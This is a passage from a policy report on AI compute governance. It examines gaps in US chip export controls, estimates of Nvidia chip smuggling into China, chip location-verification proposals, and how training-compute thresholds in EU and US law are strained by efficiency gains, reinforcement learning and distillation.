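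Aarne and Petrie (2025) still defend numerical limits in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They argue that the October 2023 update appears to have covered the relevant chips, and that widespread smuggling then replaced lawful workarounds. They expect any such limit to need regular monitoring and renegotiation as technology changes. The smuggling supports their case, because buyers would have little reason to pay smugglers for H100s if they could lawfully buy something almost as good. It is better evidence about training than about inference, because the H20 remained a lawful alternative for some inference work.

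The connection test looks like a drafting mistake, since one amendment fixed the problem permanently. Designing chips to fit under the limit is a structural weakness, because the practice returned in a new form after the amendment, though with much less effect on training. It takes between six and seven H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H800, before any losses from connecting them.

### How large a gap the limits create

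Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated the gap from data on 102 Nvidia data-centre chips released between the mid-2000s and 2025. They used each chip's peak speed, area and connection speed to check whether the American rules allowed its export, then found the highest exportable total processing performance (TPP) for each year. They compared the best exportable chip with the B300, the fastest Nvidia chip available in the United States in 2025.

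Under the January 2025 rules, which kept the October 2023 limits for processors, the best exportable chip was the H20. Nvidia's B300 had 23.6 times the H20's total processing performance (TPP). Under the 2022 rule, the ratio would have been only 3.54, because Nvidia could still have exported the H800. The ratio is also 3.54 if China can buy the H200, which has the same peak TPP as the H800. In December 2025, Washington agreed to allow H200 sales to approved customers.

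When Nvidia designed the H20, the H100 had less than seven times its TPP. Much of the larger gap opened later, because the limit stayed the same while Nvidia's chips improved. In this dataset, 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years. A fixed limit on AI chips therefore leaves buyers further behind each year if they cannot get faster chips elsewhere, whereas ordinary computers overtook the limits of the 1990s.

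The figure of 23.6 probably overstates the practical disadvantage. It compares theoretical peaks, and part of the B300's lead comes from a 4-bit number format that the H20 lacks. It also leaves out memory, where the B300 is only about twice as fast as the H20. Cost matters too, because a buyer can make up for slow chips by buying more of them, and the B300 offers only 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20. Replacing the H20 with the H200 would cut that ratio to 2.57.

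Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that any such gap would last. They compare the chip controls to Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which failed to keep the technology from Britain's rivals. The comparison is imperfect because few companies can equip an advanced chip factory. Their estimate of the gap assumes that nobody in a restricted country obtains the faster chips illegally and that no company outside American control sells comparable ones.

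## Chip smuggling and what is known of its scale, 2023–2026

Limits on what Nvidia may sell to China matter less if Chinese buyers can get the banned chips anyway, and many have. The most detailed public estimate is that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. (One H100-equivalent is the amount of AI hardware that matches the peak speed of one H100 chip.) The true figure could be less than half that or more than double, because the estimate depends on a guess about how much smuggling went undetected.

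### After the first sale

American controls govern only sales, so most owners have no duty to prove where a chip is afterwards (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, *5G CATS*, 2026). A chip may also change hands several times. Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that will use them, and server builders such as Supermicro and Dell sell others inside finished machines. The rest go through a few large distributors to many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does unless they know it plans to divert the chips to a buyer or country that the law bars from having them. A seller that sees warning signs must ask questions and may not deliberately avoid learning the answers. Foreign resellers are liable too. BIS can fine them on its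 own authority, but the Justice Department must have them extradited before it can try them, and American officials usually need a foreign government's help to see a foreign company's records.

That help has been patchy. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, and until July 2025 it required no permit to send American ones on to another country, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. In November 2026 Singapore's authorities complained of receiving "limited information or assistance" from the United States in a 2025 investigation of several companies, including the cloud firm Megaspeed. Malaysia's prime minister said the same week that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request to his government.

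Selling the chips is legal inside China, and some owners hardly hide them. One company in Shanghai offered a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips, which Nvidia has never been allowed to sell to China without a licence, as collateral for a bank loan of 96 million yuan. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* recounts that Bloomberg found the rack's serial number in the lender's filings and traced it to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. Gigabyte declined to say who had bought the rack, and reporters could not establish how it had reached Shanghai.

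Chinese developers want these chips because they are faster than Chinese ones, more plentiful and easier to write software for. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, covers 22 notable models that Chinese developers built on known hardware without foreign partners. Only two of the models were trained on Chinese chips. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. In one case, servers worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $103 million. The penalties can be light by comparison. In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a man to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China, according to Clough's *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (2026).

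### What prosecutors have proved and alleged

Investigators usually reconstruct a smuggling route from shipping and payment records, months or years after the chips have gone. The resulting court cases are the most specific evidence available, but their headline sums can greatly overstate what reached China because they often count what a suspect bought or tried to buy.

In October 2025, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports in a case from Operation Gatekeeper, a Texas-based investigation. The Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* values the chips they exported or tried to export at $160 million or more. But prosecutors estimate that only about $50 million of them arrived, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. Agents seized over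 $50 million of chips in the operation as a whole. Prosecutors also charged two other businessmen, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, with related offences, which were still allegations at the time of the announcement.

The largest case is the Supermicro indictment, which federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed in March 2026. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. The indictment does not name the manufacturer, which is not a defendant, but Reuters reported that it is widely believed to be Supermicro. One of the three defendants, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty to four counts, including obstruction of justice (The Vanguard USA, *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*). Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the manufacturer's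 Taiwan office, is a fugitive. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has moved to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*).

In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two people from Supermicro, over an order for 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. The prosecutors say 74 servers reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, and the other 56 never left Taiwan. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors want the maximum sentence of five years for four defendants. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* gives the alleged profit as $21.21 million, or nearly $290,000 for each server that reached China. Supermicro said the arrests of its former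 employees resulted from its own cooperation with the authorities.

The most recent large case concerns Earthmade Computer, a small Californian server business. Police arrested its owner, Greg Lui, on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors allege that he declared customers in Malaysia and Singapore but sent more than $300 million of restricted hardware to China. They have charged him with conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. The indictment cites an order for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million, with a packing list for Kuala Lumpur. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that an alleged accomplice later told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to China.

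In two of these cases, someone checked the buyer. Taiwanese prosecutors describe a rule requiring company staff to visit any customer that orders more than eight high-end servers. In the Supermicro case, the alleged smugglers deceived a Commerce Department inspector who came to check the machines. More inspections would presumably have caught some smugglers, but these smugglers had prepared for inspection, and in Taiwan they allegedly had help from inside the supply chain.

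### Estimating what nobody has caught

CNAS estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. This was the median of many simulations, with plausible values from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The simulations covered two routes, one in which shell companies buy small quantities from resellers and one in which cloud companies set up as fronts buy in bulk. CNAS based the number of these companies and the size of their orders on news reports where it could, and otherwise drew them from wide ranges. As a rough check, it found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS considered these figures patchy and probably unreliable.

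*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's inputs and progress, extended the period covered to the end of 2025. It separately estimated how many chips left the lawful supply chain and how many reached users in China, normally through a seller there. Epoch AI reasoned that every smuggled chip has to do both, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

For the first flow, Epoch AI added up public allegations from 2024 and 2025 and got about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro case and the reports about Megaspeed account for nearly nine-tenths of this, so the total depends heavily on two sets of unproven claims. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false reports and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling, which is the weakest step. If investigators have found 100,000 smuggled chips, the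 true total is 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and a million at 10 per cent. Epoch AI's range for the rate was about that wide. It chose about 25 per cent as the most likely value, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

For the second flow, they multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might handle in a year. One newspaper investigation in 2024 had found more than 70 sellers and another nearly 100, though the reporters spoke to only some of them. Each seller might handle between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. This gave an estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

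Averaging the two sets of simulations, with more weight on the first, produced the central figure of 660,000 and a narrower range than either method gave alone. The narrower range is justified only if the two methods tend to make different mistakes, but both use several of the same cases. The table compares the result with the CNAS estimate and one by Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy. Epoch AI compiled the figures, which are medians in H100-equivalents with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

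| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The three estimates are fairly close, but they are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Zakaria projected his figure from the CNAS one, and Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on the same work. Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers moved about two-thirds more chips in 2025 than in 2024 but three times the computing power, because many had switched to the newer Blackwell generation.

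Customs records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in Epoch AI's list of cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 130,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents. That is compatible with the larger estimate, since Malaysia is only one route. But the records do not establish that the servers contained banned chips, and the two countries' figures can also differ for innocent reasons. For instance, if a server made in Malaysia travels through Singapore, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore.

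SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, has published a figure that may be much higher than Epoch AI's estimate. It believes that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China, not counting the H20 and Nvidia's other compliant chips, and says that the Commerce Department has reached a similar conclusion. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* points out that SemiAnalysis did not give the number of chips, their generations or how it converted chips into power. Without these details, the figure does little to establish how many chips were smuggled. If it counts only the chips' rated power, it equals about 2.1 million H200s or 1.5 million B200s, both well above Epoch AI's upper bound. If it also includes the rest of the server and the network, at the rate of the 25-megawatt cluster of 20,000 H100s that Sastry and colleagues described,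 it equals about 1.2 million H100s, which is within Epoch AI's range. SemiAnalysis may also have counted chips that arrived in 2026.

Counts of individual shipments are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. In Chinese government records covering about six months, it found universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips. It counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned, so its totals are minimums. Seizure figures are also minimums. Malaysian customs stopped 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026 and 30 more in October, according to AP's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Reuters' *AI chips worth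 $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* reports that officials linked five cases to the same syndicate and valued the chips at more than 100 million ringgit, or about $24 million. That value is less than 1 per cent of the gap in the customs records for the previous two years.

### A third of China's compute and 3 per cent of the world's

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's computing power but only about 3 per cent of the world's. Its figures imply that China had acquired roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents through lawful import or domestic production, out of a world total of around 22 million. Smuggling would then have increased China's stock by more than half and raised its share of the world total from 5–6 per cent to 8–9 per cent. Across the estimate's 90 per cent range, smuggled chips provide between a fifth and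 nearly three-fifths of China's computing power.

Someone who wants the controls to preserve an American lead can be fairly satisfied with this. According to Epoch AI, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Smugglers would have to move several times as many chips to shift these shares much. Their customers also pay high prices, though the burden may be lighter than it sounds, because the Financial Times reported in September 2024 that renting Nvidia's AI chips cost less in China than in the United States.

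The same quantity of smuggled computing power looks worse to someone who wants to keep China from training leading models at all. It is about as much as xAI, one of the leading American developers, had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the H20s China imported before Washington restricted them in April 2025 provided 220,000 H100-equivalents, a third of the smuggled amount. Measured by peak speed, smuggling therefore undermined the controls more than the H20 did, although peak speed understates how useful the H20 is for running models.

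Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in one cluster, so the effect of smuggling depends on who has the chips. Sellers told reporters in 2024 about orders for 200 or 300 chips, and many handled only dozens a month. Chips scattered among hundreds of small buyers would help China use AI more than develop it. But if the allegations in the two largest cases are broadly true, most of the known volume moved in bulk, and a buyer of tens of thousands of chips is more likely to be a large developer or a cloud company. No public record lists the final owners. The controls have probably kept China's total far below America's, but this evidence gives little reason to think they have kept any determined Chinese developer from assembling a large cluster.

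### An agency with a budget of $191 million

BIS had a budget of $191 million in June 2025, about a thirteenth of what the Southeast Asian buyer in the Supermicro case allegedly spent on servers. The bureau also has to license and police exports of many other goods. Its enforcement budget had fallen in real terms even as new sanctions on Russia and the chip controls added to its work after 2022. CNAS estimated that just three reported smuggling cases generated $140 million in profit, while the bureau's annual enforcement budget was $55 million.

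The White House requested $313 million for the bureau for 2026 and $450 million for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the larger sum would close the gap, partly because the bureau's technology is out of date. CNAS argued that extra funding could pay for itself, since several of the smuggling cases documented in 2024 could each have brought a fine of over $200 million. Collecting such a fine from a foreign shell company might be difficult, though. CNAS also proposed giving informants a share of the penalties. A similar programme at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, has helped collect at least $7 billion since 2011.

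This shortage of money seems to explain only part of the leakage, which also appears to be a structural failure. Smuggling grew after BIS closed off the A800 and H800 in October 2023, and the Financial Times found that more than $1 billion of banned chips entered China in the roughly three months after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025. Malaysia's new permits did not stop smugglers from trying to use its main airport the following year. Tighter controls leave the incentive to smuggle in place, and usually strengthen it, while sellers still do not know where the chips go after the sale. A better-funded agency would catch more smugglers, but it would still find most of them after the chips had gone.

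### Asking the chip where it is

Several proposals would require chip owners to keep proving where their chips are. The simplest uses no new technology. BIS would keep a register of chips, pick some at random and tell their owners to deliver them to a nearby American embassy within a day or two. If a tenth of the chips in a data centre are missing, a random request for 30 will include at least one missing chip about 96 per cent of the time. Avellar and Grunewald expect the burden on owners to be small because data centres already replace faulty chips. Embassies, however, would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake.

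A cheaper method measures how quickly a chip answers a message. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number and times how long the chip takes to return it in a reply signed with a secret key that no other chip has. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of delay. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is no more than 500 kilometres from it. A reply from southern China, nearly 2,000 kilometres away, would take almost 20 milliseconds at best.

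A fast reply can thus rule China out, but a slow one does not show that the chip is in China, because the network may be busy. To avoid accusing honest owners, the verifier has to accept some slow replies, and each extra millisecond it allows means the chip could be another 100 kilometres away. In simulations of an ordinary 5G mobile connection, Rajaraman and colleagues found that the limit had to be 39 milliseconds above the fastest reply to accept 99.9 per cent of honest ones, which leaves almost 4,000 kilometres of uncertainty. They propose building a radio into the chip's package and using a faster kind of 5G service, which cut the margin to 2.6 milliseconds, or 260 kilometres. This design has only been simulated and would need new hardware. Wired connections should vary less than ordinary mobile ones, but the same trade-off applies.

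Timing also cannot be used to determine who is using a chip or for what, so a chip in Malaysia would pass the test even while a Chinese company rented it. A chip cannot reply while it is in a crate or a warehouse, which is when smugglers move it. The verifier would notice only that the chip had never reported or had stopped reporting, which means little unless a register lists the chips that should report and the law requires their owners to explain missing reports. Owners of chips already smuggled into China have no reason to install the necessary software.

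Location verification would cost relatively little. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software that runs on the chip and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the network of servers. Researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own, starting with Blackwell chips. But Nvidia's software is optional, and a data centre's operator can disable or remove it, so it could help an honest owner demonstrate compliance but would not constrain a smuggler. Making it compulsory could add to Chinese suspicions that American chips contain tracking features.

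The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would make the Commerce Department require location verification on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The bill would allow any verification technique that is "feasible and appropriate" at the time of enactment and does not specifically require timing signals.

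## Training thresholds and the weakening link between compute and capability, 2023–2026

Training thresholds target AI training more directly than chip tracking does, because a chip's location does not reveal what anyone trains on it. The US federal government, the European Union and three American states have adopted such thresholds since 2023. Over the same period, developers have learned to get more capability from the same compute, and to add capability in ways that barely increase the total compute used for training.

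### The legal thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP and to disclose how they handled cybersecurity and risk. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. As Ansari notes, the order also covered computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second over a fast network. That is roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In June 2026, he signed an order on frontier AI that set up a voluntary review of new models, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

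The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training starts. It must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests, but it must supply the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to these obligations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

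The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines on 2 August 2026. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The three state laws all set their training threshold at 10^26 operations. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires anyone who trains a model above that total to publish basic information about it before release and to report critical safety incidents. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copy most of these requirements, and Illinois adds a yearly independent audit.

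| Law | Training threshold | Revenue test for the fullest duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for biological data | None | – | – | October 2023; revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
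| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | $500 million | 15 days | $1 million | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | $500 million | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | $500 million | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; plans and audits from 2028 |

The revenue test exempts small companies from the heavier paperwork, but it also exempts a start-up that has raised billions from investors and sells very little, no matter how large a model it trains. In New York, the fines for missing reports or false statements apply only to developers that pass the revenue test.

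### One model, two answers

The Commission offers a rule of thumb for "dense" language models, which use all their weights to process every token:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights. The factor of 6 comes from about two operations per weight to process each token and about four more to work out how the weight should change.

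In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, a model with 405 billion parameters trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026) cites the same total from Meta's own report. An identical model released today would be at nearly four times the European threshold and well under half of the American ones. Its developer would owe the Commission a notification and a risk assessment, but the model would trigger no duties in California. To reach 10^26 FLOP with a model of this size, the developer would need to train it on about 41 trillion tokens.

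The formula can overstate training compute for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting all the parameters gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP, about six times the European threshold. The correct calculation counts only the 37 billion in use and gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the threshold.

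Even a flagship model from a leading American company can fall between the two thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If that is right, GPT-5 is not a "frontier model" under any of the three state laws, though OpenAI has not published the total and the estimate could be wrong by enough to change this. OpenAI would still count as a frontier developer if it had trained another model above 10^26 FLOP, but California requires the pre-release report only for models above that threshold.

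### Why a fixed total drifts from capability

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the compute used in training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. If that continues, the largest run will be 16 to 25 times the size of a threshold that matched the largest run two years earlier. The leading computing clusters became only about 2.5 times faster each year, so the rest of the growth must have come from elsewhere, for example from longer training. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts only a handful of models above 10^26 operations so far but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those 200 would be well behind the best models at the time.

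The compute needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues studied more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, performance that takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. At the ends of the range, that tenfold drop would take about a year and a half or nearly four years.

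That rate measures progress in text prediction, which is only loosely related to what a model can do, and the data stop before the reasoning models of 2024. The rate may also not apply to models of every size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues retrained small models with and without the main innovations of the period. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, and published results on others added less than another tenfold. An earlier estimate had put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. Most of the difference disappeared when they allowed for scale. Switching from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves far more compute in a large model than in a small one. Progress for small models has therefore been much slower than the headline rate.

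The two trends require opposite changes to the threshold. A regulator who wants to supervise the leading developers has to keep raising it as training runs grow. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. But a regulator who wants to catch every model that could help someone make a biological weapon has to keep lowering the threshold, because the compute needed for that ability falls every year. A regulator with both goals therefore cannot rely on a single threshold for long.

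European and Californian officials have mostly chosen to have their thresholds follow the frontier. The Commission treats "high-impact capabilities" as a level that moves, and it may change the threshold without new legislation, but there is no formula for when to do so. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions so that they cover models at the frontier. The same Californian law contains a finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be needed. Thresholds start falling behind the frontier again after every update, which is a structural weakness. How much harm this does depends on whether models well behind the frontier become dangerous, which cannot be determined by measuring compute.

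### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Until 2024, nearly all training compute went into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Since then, developers have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. After pre-training V3 and extending the length of text it could handle, DeepSeek used 0.2 per cent of the model's total chip-hours for the rest of its training. Training R1, the reasoning model built on V3, took about another 5 per cent of V3's total. By July 2025, xAI was presenting Grok 4 as having used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

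The American state laws and the European guidelines all count the compute used in reinforcement learning, but it is harder to measure than pre-training compute, which a developer can estimate from the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates text, much of which the developer may discard.

In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100, provided that the data are not public. Suppose that the samples are equally long and the model generates its own training data. Generation takes 2 operations per weight per token and training takes 6, so the relative total is (2 × 100) + (6 × 10) = 260. A developer that applied the usual formula to the training tokens alone would report 60. The state laws do not mention discarded samples, so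 two honest developers could reach quite different totals.

The Commission does not count some other work that contributes to a model, including training the model that scores its attempts and running experiments that only inform staff. It accepts estimates within 30 per cent of the true figure, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations may have exceeded the threshold. It also counts every operation equally, whatever the bit length of the numbers, whereas American chip controls adjust for bit length. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can train in about half the time, but its training total stays the same.

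Some capability comes from compute used after training. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it reported that the model solved 74 per cent of the problems on the AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American school students, with one attempt at each. The score rose to 83 per cent when the model's most common answer out of 64 was used, and to 93 per cent when a scoring system chose among 1,000. The training compute was the same in all three cases. Anyone with enough chips to run a model many times can therefore get better results from it without increasing the training compute on which legal thresholds are based.

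These changes also make it harder to know in advance which laws will apply. A company plans the compute for a large pre-training run months ahead, but it may keep improving a released model with reinforcement learning for as long as customers use it. The Commission treats all of this training as part of the same model's lifecycle and expects the developer to keep a running total of the compute.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

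DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming, and anyone could download the weights. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day as investors wondered whether leading AI still needed so many chips.

The $5.576 million figure that caused alarm comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, which multiplies 2.788 million hours on H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The report says this covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the 2,048 H800s in the cluster, which DeepSeek owned. SemiAnalysis put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $1 billion. DeepSeek's September 2025 paper in *Nature* put the cost of developing R1 from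 V3 at $294,000, again for chip time alone.

DeepSeek reported that V3, released only five months after Llama 3.1-405B, outperformed it on most tests with less than a tenth of the training compute. The European compute threshold covers only the Llama model, even though it was the weaker of the two on most of these tests.

Some commentators concluded that export controls had failed, because a Chinese company had come close to the best American models despite more than two years of restrictions, using chips that Washington meant to be inferior. The evidence of failure is strongest for the October 2022 rule, which allowed sales of the H800. DeepSeek's V3 is a poor test of the tighter October 2023 limits, whose effects would take time to appear because the company could keep using the chips it already had.

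Others saw the same facts as an argument for stricter controls. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, wrote that month that V3 was roughly as good as American models seven to ten months older, and that its cost was roughly in line with the industry's steady fall in costs. Developers with more chips can adopt the same methods and spend the savings on a better model. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and favours export controls, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had himself said in a July 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

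A gain in compute efficiency can preserve a country's lead in compute and still let its rival reach a dangerous capability. Suppose one country has 100,000 chips, its rival has 10,000, and a published method makes every chip ten times as productive. The first country still has ten times as much effective compute, but the rival can now do what previously took 100,000 chips. If a dangerous capability used to need 50,000, the controls no longer keep the rival from reaching it. Pilz, Heim and Brown described both results in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), as an "access effect" for those who catch up and a "performance effect" for those who are ahead.

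DeepSeek's success is compatible with controls that preserve a lead, but it counts against controls meant to keep others from getting a capability. Gundlach and colleagues find that some innovations help large models most, which would favour the side with more compute even further. However, their main example is the transformer, which everyone already uses, and later innovations may not follow the same pattern. A constant ratio of compute also does not guarantee a constant practical advantage. If both sides' models are good enough for a task, a country with ten times the compute gains little on that task beyond the ability to run more copies.

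### Distillation

A developer can also save compute through distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. They can also distill a competitor's model by paying for access and collecting its answers, without needing any of the chips that trained it.

DeepSeek's paper on R1 compares two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Reinforcement learning on the model itself brought its AIME score to 47 per cent. Training it instead on about 800,000 examples that R1 had helped to produce brought the score to 72.6 per cent. Copying a stronger model worked much better than having the small model discover the same skills alone, and it took less compute.

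A student model still needs good pre-training before distillation. Alibaba had trained its model on about 18 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took around 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If R1's examples averaged an assumed 10,000 tokens each and DeepSeek trained on them twice, the distillation took about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth as much. Finishing a model by distillation takes little compute, but a developer without the chips for pre-training has to start from a model that someone else has released.

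The laws handle distillation awkwardly. The European Commission counts the compute that a developer uses to generate private training data, but not the compute that trained the teacher model. The distilled model in DeepSeek's experiment would fall at about a third of the European threshold, though the Commission could still designate such a model because of its capabilities. New York's legislature tried to close the gap in 2025 with the original RAISE Act, which, according to JD Supra, covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. The legislature repealed that text in 2026 and replaced it with definitions like California's, which have no clause on distillation. The $5 million test would have missed many distilled models anyway, because distillation is so cheap.

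American companies began accusing Chinese rivals of distilling their models soon after R1 appeared. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed only about 150,000 of these to DeepSeek. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies issued an advisory that named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and described the distillation as "industrial-scale", according to The Next Web. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique in talks in July 2026.

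Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. In November 2026 Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer. If distillation is the main reason, the chip controls look more successful, and American companies can ask for protection from copying. Chinese developers would prefer credit for their own research.

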